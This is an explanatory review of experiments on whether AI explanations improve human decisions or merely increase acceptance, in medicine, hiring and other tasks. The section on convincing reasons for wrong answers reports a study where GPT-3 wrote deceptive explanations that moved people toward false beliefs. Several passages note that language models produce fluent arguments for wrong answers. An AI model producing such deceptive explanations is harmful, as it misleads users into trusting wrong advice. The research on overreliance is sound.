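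*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo, 2021) summarises Lebovitz's study of AI in radiology. The AI made diagnoses more ambiguous and turned routine decisions into unusual ones. The lack of information about how the model worked made the ambiguity worse, and knowing more about its training would have given the radiologists more confidence in its results.

This seems to contradict what the TREWS users said, but a doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient and order tests, while a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a scan may have nothing new to look at. An unexplained result then adds doubt without helping the radiologist resolve it. Explanations may therefore matter most where users have no quick way to check the output.

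The two groups also wanted some of the same information. The radiologists would have benefited from knowing how developers had trained the model, and the emergency physician wanted to know which patients' data they had used. The Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed also asked for this. A developer could supply it once, on a sheet like Duke's, without explaining any individual result.

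### Chatbots and AI search tools

A doctor who opens a chatbot on their own phone is closer to adopting AI freely than a nurse on duty with Sepsis Watch. Survey totals can hide this difference. For example, 48% of clinicians say they use AI at work, but that figure does not show how many chose the tool themselves, how often they use it or whether they follow its advice.

Chatbots and AI search tools can offer written reasoning and citations, which both look like explanations. Written reasoning may help a doctor follow the argument for an answer, but it may not reflect how the model produced that answer. A citation can help the doctor check the answer even though it doesn't describe how the model works. If a chatbot recommends an antibiotic and cites a treatment guideline, the doctor can open the guideline and see whether it supports the recommendation for this patient.

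A citation helps only if the doctor opens it. Some participants in the nurse-scheduling experiment overlooked even a short phrase, and checking a guideline takes far more effort. A doctor who sees a citation and doesn't open it may be treating it as a sign that the answer can be trusted. Researchers can't tell that doctor from one who reads every source by counting users. They would have to record which citations doctors open, and whether those who open them are better at rejecting wrong answers.

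## Does higher acceptance mean better decisions?

Acceptance is a sound test of explanations only if whatever makes people accept more advice also improves their decisions. Several experimenters have checked this by recording how people responded to an AI system and how many of their decisions were right.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had 102 people judge from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Eighteen worked alone, 19 saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, and 65 saw both recommendations and explanations. For half of the 24 meals, the explanation showed four similar meals that the AI had put in the same category. For the other half, it listed the main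 ingredients the AI had recognised.

Of the 65 participants, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. They did about equally well with either explanation when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredients. A developer who went by users' preferences would therefore have picked the version that made errors harder to catch.

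In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The similar meals showed the mistake because they didn't match the photograph. To use a list of ingredients, people had to compare it with the photograph and work out how much fat each ingredient contributed. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many avoided this effort by relying on the AI.

The popular version lowered accuracy only slightly here because the AI was usually right. At the reported rates, people got about 74% of the answers right with the similar meals and 73% with the ingredients. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have gotten 70.5% and 64.5% right.

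Buçinca and colleagues also asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer from its explanation, a type of task that Hoffman and colleagues recommend for studying users' mental models. This time 62% preferred the similar meals, and people predicted equally well with both explanations (64%). So the prediction task would not have shown which explanation helped people catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making their own decision.

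Explanations helped overall. People who saw them got 74% of the answers right, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations. But people's preferences were a poor guide to which explanation to use.

### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran a larger experiment with 257 students in the clinical years of a medical school in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 exam cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students chose one of five drugs for each patient, although the paper calls these choices diagnostic decisions. In one case, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack needed a drug to control the fats in his blood.

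GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplied the advice. It was right on 73.4% of the 817 questions the cases came from, while the students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without help. Khanna and colleagues told the students that the AI was right more than 70% of the time. They randomly assigned half the students to see a paragraph of medical reasoning with each piece of advice. Some students in each half saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%.

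Before seeing the advice, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They did so again afterwards. Each time, they earned:

payment in yuan = 2 − the sum of the squared errors

A student who gave 80% to the right drug and 5% to each of the others earned 1.95 yuan. One who gave 80% to a wrong drug and 5% to each of the others earned 0.45 yuan. Under this rule, students earned the most on average by reporting what they believed. They earned an average total of 108 yuan (about $15) for an hour, roughly five times the local minimum wage.

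Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage that students finally gave to the right drug.

| AI's advice | Student's first choice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | All students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | All students | 14.3% | 9.4% |

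Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in 73% of the cases, the overall effect was a gain:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

Explanations improved decisions on average. But a student who always gave 100% to the AI's first choice would have averaged about 73%, and none of the four groups did better than 72.1%. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by bringing students closer to copying the AI, as Explanation X did in the invented example of 100 recommendations.

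The clearest evidence for this comes from cases where only the student or only the AI was right at first. Explanations raised the percentage for the right drug by about 14 points when only the AI was right, and lowered it by about 14 points when only the student was. If the explanations had helped students tell good advice from bad, they would have produced the gain without a loss of the same size.

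The overall gain of 3.3 points is calculated with all errors counted as equally serious. At this level of AI accuracy, explanations would do more harm than good only if the errors they caused were more than about three and a half times as serious as the errors they prevented. If all errors were equally serious, explanations would do more harm than good only if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time, assuming that students responded to its explanations in the same way.

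With explanations, students were also more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong. On a scale from 0.2 (all five drugs equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty), their confidence averaged 0.84 without explanations and 0.89 with them. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong answer has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

Khanna and colleagues argue that showing probabilities made explanations more harmful. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points (standard error 2.4) among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points (standard error 2.1) among those who saw a single drug. With standard errors this large, the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities were more accurate on these cases than those who saw a single drug (11.6% compared with 7.3%).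 The result is therefore a weak reason to hide an AI's uncertainty from its users.

Students who had been confident but often wrong in their first choices gained most from explanations. Their overall accuracy rose by 9.9 points. Explanations made almost no difference to the overall accuracy of students whose first choices were better than average but who were unsure of them. When the AI was wrong, though, these students' accuracy fell from 22.4% to 10.0%.

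Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only to less competent users, or only when the AI is confident. They estimated the benefits from their data but tested neither policy. A confidence threshold might not separate good advice from bad very well. The recommendations that passed their threshold were right 74.4% of the time, barely more often than the AI's recommendations overall.

### How a persuasive explanation inflates belief

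Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence. Suppose a student thinks all five drugs are equally likely to be correct, and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends one of them. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the wrong drugs, the student should give the recommended drug a 73% probability of being correct, or odds of about 2.7 to 1.

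In the model, an explanation multiplies these odds:

odds with the explanation = odds without it × exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the student responds to an explanation that seems good. The exponential of their product, exp(λq), multiplies the odds. If the explanation has no appeal (q = 0), the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same. If λ is 1 and q is 0.7, the multiplier is about 2. The odds rise to 5.4 to 1, so the student gives the drug a probability of about 84% and in effect treats a 73%-accurate AI as 84% accurate.

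The student would be right to raise the odds if explanations tended to look better when the advice was right. The model assumes they look equally good either way, because a language model writes a fluent argument for whichever answer it gave. Khanna and colleagues didn't measure how good the explanations seemed, so they tested the model's predictions but not this assumption.

They also used the students' answers to calculate how accurate an ideal reasoner would have to think the AI was to change its mind by the same amount. For example, a student who goes from 30% to 85% treats the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.) On average, students with explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong.

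Most of this excess trust was there without explanations, when the figures were 83.9% for right advice and 75.8% for wrong advice. The problem is the 79.2% for wrong advice, which deserves less weight than the AI's average record justifies. Students who can recognise good advice should give it more weight than that record justifies, so the 88.2% is not a mistake in itself. The gap between the two figures was about 8 points without explanations and 9 points with them, so by this measure explanations increased trust but barely changed students' ability to tell right advice from wrong.

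### Clinicians shown biased models

Regulators have called for explanations partly because they might help clinicians notice a model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on practising clinicians. The sample was 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (Belli, 2023). The clinicians assessed cases of real patients with respiratory failure, and half of them saw image-based explanations with the AI's decisions.

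*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports how accurately clinicians diagnosed patients when they saw ordinary models and models with a deliberate, systematic bias. Accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when clinicians saw an ordinary model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model, and explanations did not mitigate the drop.

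According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information that the biased models used, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Like the hospital's name in Gilpin and colleagues' example, these highlights were a reason to reject the model. But the clinicians had to work out for themselves that a highlighted area was irrelevant, and Jabbour and colleagues showed each of them only six AI predictions, which gave them few chances to notice a pattern.

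An explanation may add little even when a model's predictions are useful. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the predictions. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review classed this experiment and seven others, about 16% of the studies it covered, among the most reliable in the field.

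### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that argue for a false conclusion. They had GPT-3, an early language model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for true and false news headlines. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's verdict, some with the explanation and some without, and could change their rating.

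Even without explanations, wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Honest explanations often support what people already think, which leaves them less room to change their ratings, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that false arguments are more convincing. The researchers had picked the best of several explanations that GPT-3 wrote for each headline, so the model's typical output would probably have persuaded fewer people.

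Participants found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion, so they weren't responding only to the presence of an explanation, as they would to a placebo. But checking the logic is an incomplete safeguard, because a valid argument can start from a false premise.

In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), 162 participants classified items in tasks where it was hard to tell whether an answer was right. They gave their own answer first and then saw a prediction from "SAL3", which was presented as a machine-learning system but was really a random classifier, wrong half the time. People who also saw plausible but misleading explanations switched to SAL3's answer significantly more often, felt more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system. Since SAL3's answers were random, following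 them more often could not be expected to improve people's decisions.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave participants the evidence they needed to catch an algorithm's errors. The 218 participants read six job applicants' CVs and rated each applicant's suitability from 0% to 100% with the help of the algorithm's score. Three scores were accurate and three had a downward bias of 40%. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

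In the inaccurate cases, the charts contained errors that participants could check. One chart showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV described fluent English. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected such contradictions to make people suspicious. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

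Participants partly noticed the errors. On average, their ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points and from the accurate ones by 15. The charts made them feel they understood the algorithm better but did not raise their trust in it, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect on their behaviour. The finding about the charts needs to be replicated because it comes from an exploratory analysis, after the planned tests of explanations found no effect.

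### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice that one would have rejected after more careful thought. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations might both reduce and increase this bias. Its 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how much features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the AI's inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

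On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so taking this AI's advice made their answers less accurate overall.

People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how perceived transparency was related to harmful switches, in standardised units. An effect of 0.2 means that when one quantity rises by one standard deviation, the other rises by 0.2 standard deviations.

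- The direct effect was −0.255, which fits the idea that people who understand the AI's reasoning can spot its mistakes.
- Greater trust in the AI's competence contributed +0.211.
- Holding the AI more responsible for the result contributed +0.217.

The effects of trust and responsibility outweighed the direct effect, so people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches overall (+0.173). Responsibility could matter in a hospital too, because a doctor who feels that the antibiotic program shares the blame for a mistake may check its recommendations less carefully.

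This is weaker evidence than a comparison between the groups with and without explanations. Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanations but not people's opinions of the AI. Someone who readily trusts machines might rate the AI highly and also follow more of its wrong advice. Receiving explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones, and both could be due to chance. The experiment suggests how explanations could have opposing effects, but it doesn't establish that they made decisions worse.

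### Explanations that make answers easier to check

An explanation is most useful when it makes checking an answer much easier than finding it. Sadeghi and colleagues illustrate this with mazes. Solving a maze can be hard, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it to see whether it hits a wall. The route is therefore an explanation that proves the answer.

Sadeghi and colleagues also describe a theory from Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In this account, people rely too much on an AI when understanding its explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, and neither is easy. If the task is easy, they can ignore the explanation and judge the answer directly. So explanations should help most with tasks that are hard to do but have answers that are easy to check.

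The theory fits several of these results. The similar meals in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave people a quick visual check. The medical reasoning in Khanna and colleagues' experiment didn't, because students had to know which drug suited the patient to judge whether the argument was sound. The theory fits the hiring experiment less clearly. Participants could have checked the charts against the CV, but they had to compare five features for each applicant, and nothing prompted them to do so.

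An explanation can also expose a system that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a study of a program that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. When the explanation revealed this, people trusted the program less, as they should have. It was probably easier to see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf than to interpret the highlighted areas of a medical image.

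Explaining a system more openly doesn't guarantee this benefit. Sadeghi and colleagues also describe a study in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people how a simple model worked. On average, these people stayed closer to the model's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The researchers had expected them to be better at correcting large errors.

Designers can try to make people check an AI's recommendations before accepting them. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which restricting access to the AI's recommendations forced people to reason for themselves. This significantly reduced over-reliance, but people found it more demanding, which could make them less willing to use such a system. If two versions of the antibiotic program competed for customers, the one that made doctors reason for themselves might sell less even if it led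 to better prescriptions.

Asking people for their own answer first doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from accepting wrong advice. The medical students, the people classifying items with SAL3 and the people judging car prices all answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet many still switched to it when it was wrong.

### When acceptance and decision quality rise together

Acceptance and decision quality can rise together simply because the AI is right more often than its users, as in the invented example. This is close to what happened to the medical students. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case, because its participants saw only correct advice. Explanations improved their accuracy, but any explanation that made them agree more often would have done the same.

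An AI can be accurate on average and still be usually wrong for some groups of patients. Suppose the antibiotic program is right for 80% of patients overall but only 30% of patients with kidney disease. A persuasive explanation could improve prescriptions across the hospital while making them worse for kidney patients. The hospital would have to check each group separately to notice this, because the overall acceptance rate and number of right decisions would both have gone up.

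An explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong can raise or lower acceptance. Suppose a program's recommendations are right for 80% of patients in general but only 30% of patients with kidney disease, and doctors accept 60% of the recommendations for each group, whether right or wrong. With an ideal explanation, doctors would accept every right recommendation and reject every wrong one. Acceptance would rise to 80% for patients in general and fall to 30% for patients with kidney disease, but decisions would improve for both groups.

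A rise in acceptance is a good sign only if doctors had been rejecting too much correct advice and most of the advice they newly accept is correct. To find out, a hospital would have to follow up a sample of patients and establish which recommendations were correct. It could then count the doctors' correct decisions directly instead of inferring them from the acceptance rate.
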